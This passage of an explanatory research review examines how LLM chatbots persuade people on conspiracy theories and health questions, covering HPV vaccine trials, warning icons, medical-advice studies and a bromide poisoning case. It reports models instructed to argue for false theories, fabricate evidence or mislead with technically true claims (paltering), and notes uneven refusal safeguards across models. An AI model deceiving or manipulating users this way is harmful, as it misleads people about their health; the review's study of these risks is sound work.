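Between the second and third experiments, the effect of arguing for a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of arguing against one hardly changed. The third experiment was exploratory, and participants were not randomised between the two. Those in the third were about eleven years younger on average. But if a difference between the groups had caused the fall, it would probably have changed the effect of arguing against a theory as well.

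The instruction made the model less persuasive in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often drifted into arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, but its effect on belief was only 64% of the standard model's. By a rough calculation from these figures, each of these changes accounts for about half of the total drop in persuasiveness.

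GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such instruction. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and refused in most of the rest. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. The other three models in the experiment followed their instructions at least 88% of the time. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

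A developer's safeguards against one kind of persuasion may not extend to others. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation or child sexual abuse, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. But Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of its conversations. A model with such safeguards could therefore either refuse or agree to argue for false health claims.

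### Accurate claims that mislead

An instruction to be accurate should stop a model from making up a clinical trial, but it may not stop the model from describing a real trial and leaving out the four others that found no benefit. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways LLMs can deceive, separates fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", which means misleading people with technically true statements through framing or selective emphasis. Researchers who study human communication use the term "paltering" for deliberately misleading people with true statements.

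The third experiment suggests that GPT-4o can palter fairly well. In the conversations where it followed instructions both to argue for the theory and to make only accurate claims, it would have raised belief by nearly 8 points. Debunking still changed belief more, but only by about 3 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 6.

Being accurate didn't seem to make the unrestricted models much less persuasive either. In the second experiment, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, almost exactly the average for all promoting conversations. In the fourth experiment, three models promoted theories. About 41% of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini, but Claude raised belief the most and Gemini the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also declined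 to promote the theory more often. Still, these results fit the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive.

Misleading people with true claims would matter less if models rarely did it in practice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which a persuader, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, argued for a right or wrong answer to a question. Only 1.4% contained misleading statements without outright false ones. This may understate how often models mislead with true claims, because the instructions allowed them to lie and they didn't have to rely on true claims to mislead. Misleading statements are also hard to spot. The two researchers who coded sample conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything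 else they looked for, including which were false.

Checking each claim separately does not solve this problem. Suppose someone asks about a herbal remedy for joint pain, and a chatbot replies that people have used it for centuries and that patients in a trial had less pain after eight weeks. Both statements could be true even if patients given a placebo improved just as much. A useful instruction would have to cover the whole answer, for example by requiring the model to give the best evidence against its conclusion. The third experiment did not test such an instruction.

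An instruction to be accurate also works only if the model can recognise which claims are false. GPT-4o could probably recognise false claims about the Moon landing or the assassination of John F. Kennedy, because its training text presumably contains many detailed rebuttals of those conspiracy theories. For a new treatment, the main source might be the company selling it, and a model that has only the company's account could follow the instruction and still repeat a false claim. Anyone who wants to mislead people can also avoid the restriction by leaving the instruction out, unless the developer has built the restriction into the model, as OpenAI seems to have largely done with GPT-5.2.

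### Science questions, and what carries over to health

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and most people have heard that they are probably false. Jones and colleagues studied something closer to an ordinary request for information. Their participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, one of them correct, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. The questions were hard enough that people did no better than chance on average.

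In each participant's last conversation in the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against their answer to a question on which they had little confidence. It persuaded people 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment also found no advantage for true claims on such questions.

Across all four experiments combined, the models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for true claims and 71% of the time when arguing for false ones. Nearly all of the advantage for true claims came from people who were already confident in their first answer. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident and about 17 points for someone 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident in a correct answer were harder to talk out of it.

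Even people who were confident in a correct answer were not very hard to talk out of it. In the third experiment, the last question was the one on which participants were most confidently correct, with an average confidence of 95%. After a conversation with GPT-4.5, 42% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% when the model only stated the wrong answer without arguing for it.

Part of the truth advantage may also have arisen because the models sometimes conceded. They did so in 8% of conversations when arguing for a wrong answer and almost never when arguing for a right one. Without those conversations, the combined advantage was weak enough that it could be due to chance. In the last experiment, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. A model that follows instructions more reliably may therefore be better at defending a falsehood.

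In that last experiment, people were worse than GPT-5 at arguing for wrong answers. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. GPT-5's smaller drop could be due to chance, but it would make sense if people are used to judging a claim partly by how well someone can defend it. That habit works less well with an LLM, which can produce a fluent explanation for either answer.

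These results probably apply to many health questions. People mostly ask a chatbot about a symptom or a drug because they don't know the answer, and in that situation true claims had almost no advantage over false ones. Someone with firm and correct knowledge, such as a nurse asking about a familiar drug, should be better protected against false claims. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* provides some direct evidence that debunking works on health topics, but it does not cover chatbots that argue for false health beliefs.

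An ordinary chatbot that hasn't been told to argue for a position should argue for false claims much less often than these models did. But when it makes a mistake or relies on a distorted source, it gives the same kind of confident, detailed explanation. The participants who talked to a chatbot that was allowed to lie found it no more biased than one that mostly told the truth.

Users might instead learn from experience which chatbots to trust. Jones and colleagues tested this by making some advisors right on the first four questions and others wrong on all four. In the third experiment, when participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, the advisor that had been wrong persuaded only 21% of them on the last question, compared with 67% for the one that had been right. When participants did not see the answers, the advisor that had been wrong persuaded 48% and the one that had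 been right persuaded 38%, so four wrong answers did not detectably reduce an advisor's persuasiveness. Health advice rarely comes with such clear feedback. Most colds go away whatever people take for them, and someone who takes a useless supplement to prevent heart disease may not find out for decades, if ever.

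## Chatbot conversations compared with written health information: the HPV vaccine trials

Most of the experiments described so far compared a persuasive chatbot with either no message or an unrelated chat. But someone with a health question can usually read a leaflet or a health agency's web page instead, and a chatbot adds little if those work just as well.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, compared chatbots with government health materials among parents whose children were not known to have had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and throat cancers. The materials raised the parents' intention to vaccinate at least as much as the chatbots did. A year earlier, a larger trial in China found that parents with access to a chatbot were almost four times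 as likely to get a daughter vaccinated or book an appointment. The two trials compared different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

### Four groups of parents

Sehgal and colleagues ran their trial online in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom from March to May 2025, with 1,297 parents of children aged 11 to 17 (12 to 17 in the UK). On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child in the next 12 months at 27 out of 100. They gave this answer at least a week before the main session, which made it harder for them to guess what the researchers hoped to see.

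The researchers then randomly assigned each parent to one of four groups. One group got no message and went straight to the questions. Another read 589 to 680 words about the vaccine from their own country's health authorities and could not move on for three minutes. The other two groups spent at least three minutes talking with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to persuade the parents and had given it each parent's main reason for hesitating.

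The two chatbots' instructions differed by one sentence. The default chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, with long answers and bullet points. The conversational chatbot had an extra instruction to keep its replies conversational and no longer than three sentences.

This tested persuading people of something true. A clinician checked 50 replies chosen at random from those that relied most on evidence and found them all accurate.

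Right after the session, all three groups that received information had a higher intention to vaccinate than the group that received no message. Cohen's d was 0.53 for the government materials, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a medical news report, says the materials raised intention by 13.5 points out of 100. The conversational chatbot raised it by about 5 points less than the materials did, and the default chatbot's effect was not clearly different from theirs.

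If the trial had compared chatbots only with the no-message group, it would have looked like a success for chatbots. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the study's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026).

### How long the effects lasted

The researchers asked the parents again after 15 and 45 days. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the results in points for a smaller sample of 930 parents who had completed the session and passed the researchers' checks. The table shows how much higher intention was in each group than in the group with no message.

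| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government materials | 12.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Default chatbot | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Conversational chatbot | 7.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

In this earlier version, neither chatbot had a clear effect at either follow-up. The published results differ slightly. According to ReachMD, the materials (d = 0.18) and the conversational chatbot (d = 0.11) still had an effect after 15 days, and only the materials did after 45 days (d = 0.17, or 5.9 points). The difference between the two chatbots at 15 days is probably noise, because it would be odd for the one that was weaker at first to have the more lasting effect, and the two were almost level at 15 days in the earlier version.

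The default chatbot's effect may not have disappeared. The estimate was still 3.9 points after 45 days, or 38% of the original effect, which is about the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found remaining a month after political conversations. But only 671 parents were left in the vaccine trial by then, so the plausible range is wide, from slightly below zero to about 9 points, and the effect could also have vanished.

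The evidence that the written materials had a more lasting effect than the chatbots is mixed. After 45 days, the materials were 5.6 points ahead of the conversational chatbot, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. They were also 3.5 points ahead of the default chatbot, but that difference could be due to chance.

The three-minute minimum probably helped the written materials more than the chatbots. Neil Sehgal, the study's first author, told Penn Engineering that hesitant parents might not choose to spend three minutes on a health agency's web page. Parents in the trial could leave either the chatbot or the materials after three minutes, but they stayed with the default chatbot for about five, 70 seconds longer than with the materials. Outside an experiment, a chatbot could be more persuasive than written materials because people keep reading it.

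Dropout may also have made the chatbots look more persuasive than they were. ReachMD reports that fewer parents in the chatbot groups completed the session, and those who left may have been the least open to vaccination.

### Intention and vaccination

Neither the chatbots nor the materials increased the share of parents who reported at 15 or 45 days that their child had been vaccinated. They also did not lead parents to donate more to an immunisation charity or click more often on a vaccination booking link. Intentions to vaccinate against flu and COVID-19 did not change either, so whatever parents learned about HPV did not make them more favourable to vaccines in general.

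This is weak evidence that the conversations had no effect on vaccination. The parents had said what they might do within a year, but the trial followed them for only 45 days. In the earlier version of the paper, reported vaccination at the end of that period was about 3 percentage points higher with the default chatbot than with no message, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. An increase of 5 points, which would matter a great deal to a vaccination programme, is therefore possible.

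Earlier research gives some reason for pessimism. Sehgal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 88 randomised trials in which providing information or correcting misinformation had no detectable effect on vaccination rates. Results for HPV vaccination alone are more mixed. *Multilevel Targets for Promoting Pediatric HPV Vaccination*, a 2025 review, covers 34 studies of programmes aimed at parents, most of which tried to improve knowledge and attitudes. Sixteen studies found an improvement in vaccination, six had mixed results and twelve found no improvement. Parents also need time, money and access to a doctor, which a conversation does not provide.

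### Two weeks with a chatbot in China

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did find a change in behaviour. The trial ran from January to May 2024 and included 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in Shanghai and in Anhui, a province with many rural areas. None of the girls had been vaccinated or had an appointment. The researchers randomised 180 school classes, so all participating parents in a class were in the same group.

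Parents in half the classes had access to a chatbot for two weeks. It used GPT-4 with retrieval-augmented generation to draw its answers from a database of Chinese health authorities' information, which public health experts had checked. Parents could talk to an "expert" persona, which gave detailed answers with references, or a "nurse" persona, which was warmer and used simpler language. The control group received usual care, meaning any existing local promotion of the vaccine.

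After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Most of these cases were self-reported appointments. Official records confirmed only 18 vaccinations, 17 in the chatbot group and one in the control group. Appointments could also be far off, because the most popular version of the vaccine was in short supply and usually had a wait of six months or more.

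The chatbot had a much larger effect on whether parents asked a health professional about the vaccine. In the chatbot group 49% did so, compared with 18% in the control group. The chatbot group's knowledge scores also rose, from 6.3 to 7.1 correct answers out of ten, while the control group's hardly changed.

But the chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. The share who were willing fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Confidence in the vaccine did not clearly differ between the groups either. This pattern is the reverse of the one in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, where intentions rose but behaviour did not measurably change.

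### Why the two trials differ

The control groups are the most obvious difference. Hou and colleagues compared the chatbot with usual care, so a leaflet with the same information might have worked as well. The chatbot group also received a link to the chatbot every four days, while the control group received no equivalent. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders alone may have increased interest in the vaccine.

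The researchers' figures suggest that something besides the conversations had an effect. The chatbot's records confirmed that 1,051 parents had held a real conversation with it, and 69 of these (6.6%) had a daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment. By subtraction, 23 of the other 243 parents in the group (9.5%) did the same. Some of these 243 had probably used the chatbot under details the researchers couldn't match, or had a relative use it for them. But if the conversations had caused the whole effect, the rate should have been higher among confirmed users than among the rest, and it was slightly lower.

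In the US trial *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about 4 points more than a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). However, Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while they talked with the chatbot for an average of twelve, so the chatbot's advantage may depend on the extra time.

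Length of use is less likely to explain the result in China than the two weeks of access might suggest, because most parents used the chatbot only briefly. The typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, almost exactly the minimum Sehgal and colleagues set. Only a quarter of users spent more than about nine minutes with the chatbot. Parents who used it more often were about twice as likely to vaccinate or book, but parents already planning to book also had more reason to come back. Two weeks of access may have helped because parents could use the chatbot when they had a question and then had time to call a clinic.

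The setting probably mattered more. In the parts of China that Hou and colleagues studied, families paid for the vaccine themselves, at $48 a dose for a domestic version and $183 for the most popular imported one. Fewer than 5% of Chinese girls aged 9 to 14 had received it. Many parents there were willing to vaccinate but hadn't, and a chatbot that told them about prices, clinics and appointments addressed some of what was stopping them. In the United States about 60% of adolescents have been vaccinated, so the parents of the rest are more likely to have objections. Those Sehgal and colleagues recruited had an average intention to vaccinate of only 27 out of 100, and booking information is of little use to parents who don't want the vaccine.

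The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues showed a similar division between changing sceptics' opinions and getting supporters to act. The two vaccine trials fit this pattern fairly well, since the trial that changed parents' intentions recruited mostly reluctant parents, while the one that changed their behaviour recruited mostly willing ones. The trials differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

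Sehgal and colleagues mention two further differences. Trust in AI is more than twice as high in China as in the three countries they studied, and in spring 2025 the US government was spreading unreliable information about vaccines. Neither difference explains why the written materials did as well as the chatbot, since distrust of the government should have made the written materials less persuasive too.

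A trial that gave willing parents either a chatbot or a good leaflet, and sent both groups the same reminders, would help settle the question. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes two planned trials of another HPV chatbot, one comparing it online with a CDC pamphlet and one in Baltimore clinics. Sehgal's group hopes to test chatbots that also schedule appointments and send reminders. Newer models may also do better, since those of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

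### Structure, length and tone

In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, a chatty, informal chatbot was, if anything, less persuasive than the default chatbot, which answered in bullet points. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the friendlier style helped. Parents found the default chatbot, but not the informal one, more empathetic than the government materials.

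The default style might have done better because its answers were better organised, or because they were longer and gave parents more information. The default chatbot wrote an average of 821 words per conversation, compared with 373 for the conversational one. A single instruction changed tone, layout and length together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

The government materials were shorter than the default chatbot's replies and did at least as well, possibly because they had fewer unnecessary words. Sehgal and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, rate each sentence for its use of 23 persuasion strategies, though nobody checked its ratings against human ones. The materials scored almost twice as high for evidence as either chatbot, and far higher for information about cancer prevention. The chatbots used many of their sentences to acknowledge the parent's feelings and invite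 questions, which the materials hardly did. These ratings fit the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that persuasive effects rise with the number of factual claims.

A second analysis seems to contradict this. Among the parents who talked with a chatbot, those whose conversations contained more evidence ended up less willing to vaccinate. But Sehgal and colleagues warn against treating these associations as causal. The parents helped steer their conversations, and a sceptical parent who keeps asking about side effects will get more evidence than one who is already convinced.

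The trial in China has a similar problem. Among confirmed users, 9.6% of the parents who had talked to the "nurse" vaccinated a daughter or booked, compared with 5.2% of those who had talked only to the "expert". Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that simple, conversational language works better. However, the parents chose which one to talk to, so those who tried the nurse may already have been more interested.

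*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about structure, because it compared texts of similar length. The study compared professional fact-checkers' articles about false COVID-19 claims from 2020 with articles about the same claims by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all very old models by now. Software scored both sets on features that researchers associate with persuasive health communication. The LLM articles scored lower on evidence, credibility, certainty and appeals to moral values. Standard readability formulas also rated them harder to read.

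Ninety-nine Americans each compared five pairs of articles, one written by an LLM and the other by fact-checkers, without knowing that an LLM had written any of them. They found the LLM article clearer in about 62% of the 495 comparisons, and more complete and more persuasive in almost the same share. They found the fact-checkers' article more persuasive in 29%.

The readers' explanations were mostly about organisation and tone. They liked that the LLM articles began with the main point, left out side issues, and sounded calm and neutral. They found some of the fact-checkers' articles scattered, opinionated or even angry. A readability formula would not capture most of this, because it measures the length of words and sentences, not the order of the argument. Emphasising authority did not seem to help, since readers were more likely to find the LLM article persuasive when it referred to authority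 less than the human one did.

This result may not mean that LLMs are better writers than fact-checkers in general. The fact-checkers' articles averaged 765 words, but the comparison used only those between 250 and 350 words, which may not have been their best work. The fact-checkers also wrote in the first months of the pandemic, when much was uncertain, while the models had presumably learned from later accounts of the same rumours. Finally, readers rated how persuasive the articles seemed, but nobody measured whether their beliefs changed.

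In the vaccine trial, parents' ratings of effectiveness did not predict the immediate effect on their intentions well. They rated both chatbots as less effective than the government materials, yet the default chatbot raised their intentions to vaccinate about as much. The ratings also favoured the human text this time, so readers do not always prefer LLM writing. Health agencies edit their pages for the general public, and those pages, like the LLM articles, tend to be focused and calm.

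Some readers in Zhou and colleagues' study also saw references to reputable organisations as a sign of professionalism, but the researchers note that citations can give this impression even when they are wrong or the source does not exist.

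## What people do with wrong or misunderstood health advice

The HPV chatbots argued for something true, but *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) exposed 477 American adults to wrong health information from a chatbot. People trusted it more when the chatbot was more conversational.

Correct answers don't always help people, either. In a large British trial, LLMs could nearly always identify a patient's possible condition from a full description, but most people who used the same LLMs could not.

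### Warning icons and verification buttons

Liao and Sundar's participants believed they were trying out a new health assistant based on ChatGPT. They actually all saw the same scripted conversation, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on the study. The experiment therefore tested people's reactions, not any particular model. One of the false claims was that ginger can beat chemotherapy as a cancer treatment, according to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026).

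Only the more conversational version of the assistant, called Aida, greeted people, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing.

Liao and Sundar attribute the difference in trust to the "negative machine heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The conversational style weakened that assumption, and people who saw Aida as less machine-like found its answers more credible. But Век reports that the style did not make them think Aida was more accurate or objective, so they seem to have trusted it more only because they had less reason to doubt it.

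The paper's abstract and McVerry's account give the direction of these effects but not their size, so the style may matter a lot or only a little. The explanation is less certain than the effects, because Liao and Sundar credited a different shortcut in an earlier conference abstract on the experiment. They called it the social presence heuristic, roughly the feeling of dealing with another person.

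A conversational style didn't help in the vaccine trial, but the conversational answers were also much shorter. Aida's two versions contained the same health claims.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar effect among 199 people answering general-knowledge questions. Each person answered six questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil for plant diversity, and saw answers from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot got three wrong. People were more likely to agree with its wrong answers when it was warm.

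Liao and Sundar also randomly assigned participants to one of four verification designs. One group had no way to check Aida's claims. A second saw a cue suggesting that the claims might need checking, but couldn't check them. A third had to click a button to check the information before going on, and a fourth could click the button or skip it. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a button that didn't work.

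People who saw the cue trusted Aida about as much as people with no verification option. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and they also found the claims much less credible.

One likely reason is that a general warning applies to everything a chatbot writes, so it doesn't help people decide which claims to doubt. Clicking the button presumably told people whether evidence supported the claim they were reading. If so, what they learned may have mattered more than the act of checking.

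Two experiments in *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, with 1,223 participants in total, fit this explanation. A misleading AI-generated article influenced participants' reasoning. Warning participants in advance about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not clearly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer did not help either. Debunking the article's content reduced its influence, but only combining the debunking with the advance warning eliminated it.

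People may also overlook a warning. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which labelling a nutrition text as AI-written barely changed how people rated it. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source.

When checking Aida's claims was optional, 61 of 122 people did it. Their lower trust is weak evidence that checking reduces trust, because people who choose to check may already be more suspicious or careful. The required check provides better evidence because people were randomly assigned to it, and trust seems to have dropped in that group too.

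Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that this self-selection is strong. Their participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others nothing. An optional button may therefore mostly help people who are already careful.

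Checking an ordinary chatbot's answer is also harder than in Liao and Sundar's experiment, where it took one click, because people usually have to find and read another source. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI tool tended to answer more accurately, while people who searched the web did not, though participants chose which to use. Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on medical questions, by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw an AI's answers could consult other sources. Searching the web made them more accurate, but overall they still did worse than people without AI.

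In the survey by Yun and Bickmore, asking a professional was the most popular way to validate health information from the internet, preferred by 40 of 132 respondents. Asking a professional is little help to someone who turned to a chatbot because they could not get an appointment.

Liao and Sundar tested verification only on false information, so their experiment can't show whether a check would also reassure people about true claims. This matters because a button that made people doubt everything would not be an improvement. Links to sources are also a problem because they can increase trust even when nobody opens them.

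### Judging an answer by reading it

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise a bad medical answer by reading it. The study, led from the MIT Media Lab and later published in *NEJM AI*, used 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. The researchers had an LLM answer the same questions. The model dates from 2024 at the latest, so it is far behind current ones.

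Four practising physicians judged whether each of the LLM's answers was accurate, choosing between yes, maybe and no. By their combined scores, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy. The low-accuracy group could include answers that weren't wrong, such as one that a single physician marked yes and the other three marked maybe.

The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public. In the first, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

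Participants in the second experiment rated answers without knowing who had written them. They found the accurate AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors', even when that meant acting on potentially harmful advice or seeking unnecessary medical care.

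This doesn't mean that people rate bad AI advice as highly as a doctor's best advice, because the doctors' answers were short website replies that averaged 47 words and sometimes contained typing errors. Participants also found the AI answers easier to understand. Their willingness to follow the advice was hypothetical, because they were reading answers to other people's questions.

A bad answer can be hard to recognise. In one of the questions, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. The LLM said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical training has no obvious reason to object to the LLM's answer, and its cautious wording may even make it seem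 more trustworthy.

People's trust does depend on who they think gave the advice. In the third experiment, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers said that a doctor had provided them. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 US adults read fictional conversations where the advice came from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. People trusted the human nurse more, but their trust depended most on how intuitive the advice seemed. Judging advice this way offers little protection when wrong advice sounds sensible.

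### Correct answers that don't reach the user

Participants in these experiments read finished answers, whereas real users first have to explain what is wrong with them and then work out what the answer means for them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*) tested how well people manage this. The Oxford-led trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which relies on retrieval-augmented generation. All three are far behind the models of late 2026.

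Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Participants chose between five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based their choice on. The researchers compared the named conditions with lists of relevant conditions from four other doctors.

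Three of the groups each used one of the LLMs. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site.

The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often the models mentioned at least one relevant condition with and without a human user. The last column shows how often the models chose the right course of action without a user.

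| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation with a participant | Right course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. With an LLM's help, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

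Participants did not always give the model the information it needed. Models mentioned a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. Doctors interview patients partly because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

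Even more information was lost between the model's answer and the participant's decision. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in at most about half as many cases. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions, and 39% of these were on the lists, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. This comparison may make participants look worse than they were, because the researchers counted every condition that a model's reply listed, even though a condition listed among several others is not a clear diagnosis.

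The models also made mistakes that had little to do with what people left out. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended an incomplete US phone number and then Australia's emergency number. Some participants noticed mistakes and redirected the conversation, and one withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

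Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time on average, so better communication alone would not have solved everything. That rate is well above the 20% expected from guessing, but it would still lead many people to go to the wrong place for care or stay home when they should not.

Tests without human users did not reveal these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the participants with LLMs, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did. Their results hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

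Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using those models will do better too. The older models already identified relevant conditions nearly every time when given all the facts, so more medical knowledge would not have helped them much with identifying conditions. A newer model might help users more by asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation, but only a trial with real users could show whether it does.

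The trial may also differ from real life in ways that are hard to predict. Participants earned £2.25 for assessing somebody else's symptoms, so they had less reason to be thorough than someone in pain, but they were also under less stress. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results might differ for rarer ones. The control group might have done worse in a country without a familiar public website like the NHS's.

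### A poisoning without a transcript

Bean and colleagues could trace what went wrong because they had a record of every conversation. Outside an experiment, doctors and researchers often have no such record. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a 60-year-old man who had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning.

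The doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when the man was lucid enough to explain the substitution. They never saw the conversation. In their 2025 case report, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what answer he had received.

DeVerna and colleagues describe the man as following the chatbot's advice, but this is uncertain without the conversation. ChatGPT may have recommended eating sodium bromide, or it may have listed bromide as a replacement for chloride in some chemical uses, which the man then applied to his food. Better medical information in the model might prevent the first kind of mistake. Preventing the second would require a question about what he wanted the substitute for, or a warning not to eat it.

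The case is unusual because someone connected the illness with a chatbot. DeVerna and colleagues argue that most such harm goes unrecorded. A doctor's advice leaves a note in the patient's file, a harmful drug can lead to an official report, and regulators can look up a misleading advertisement. But normally only the user and the company can see a conversation with a commercial chatbot. The user may not realise anything went wrong, either. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may get a diagnosis months later and never connect the delay with the conversation.

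The bromide case shows that such harm can happen, but the lack of records means nobody knows how common it is. The small number of published cases could mean that harm is rare or that many cases go unrecorded.

Surveys can't fill the gap. KFF found a correlation between endorsing vaccine myths and often using social media or AI chatbots for health information, but it is harder to interpret because researchers can't see whether the chatbots repeated the myths or corrected them.

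### Records, safeguards and liability

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a legal right to their own health conversations so they can show them to a doctor. They also want AI companies to disclose harmful exchanges so someone can collect and investigate them, as with drug side effects. These measures would help most in cases like the bromide poisoning, where the harm is sudden and a doctor can ask about its cause. They would miss many cases of false reassurance, because the user has no reason to report anything.

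Companies also have little incentive to report their own failures, so DeVerna and colleagues want independent researchers to have continuing access to chatbots already in use, in every language the companies offer. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues say compliance has fallen far short. Access would also have to protect users' privacy, because their conversations with chatbots can contain diagnoses and other sensitive details.

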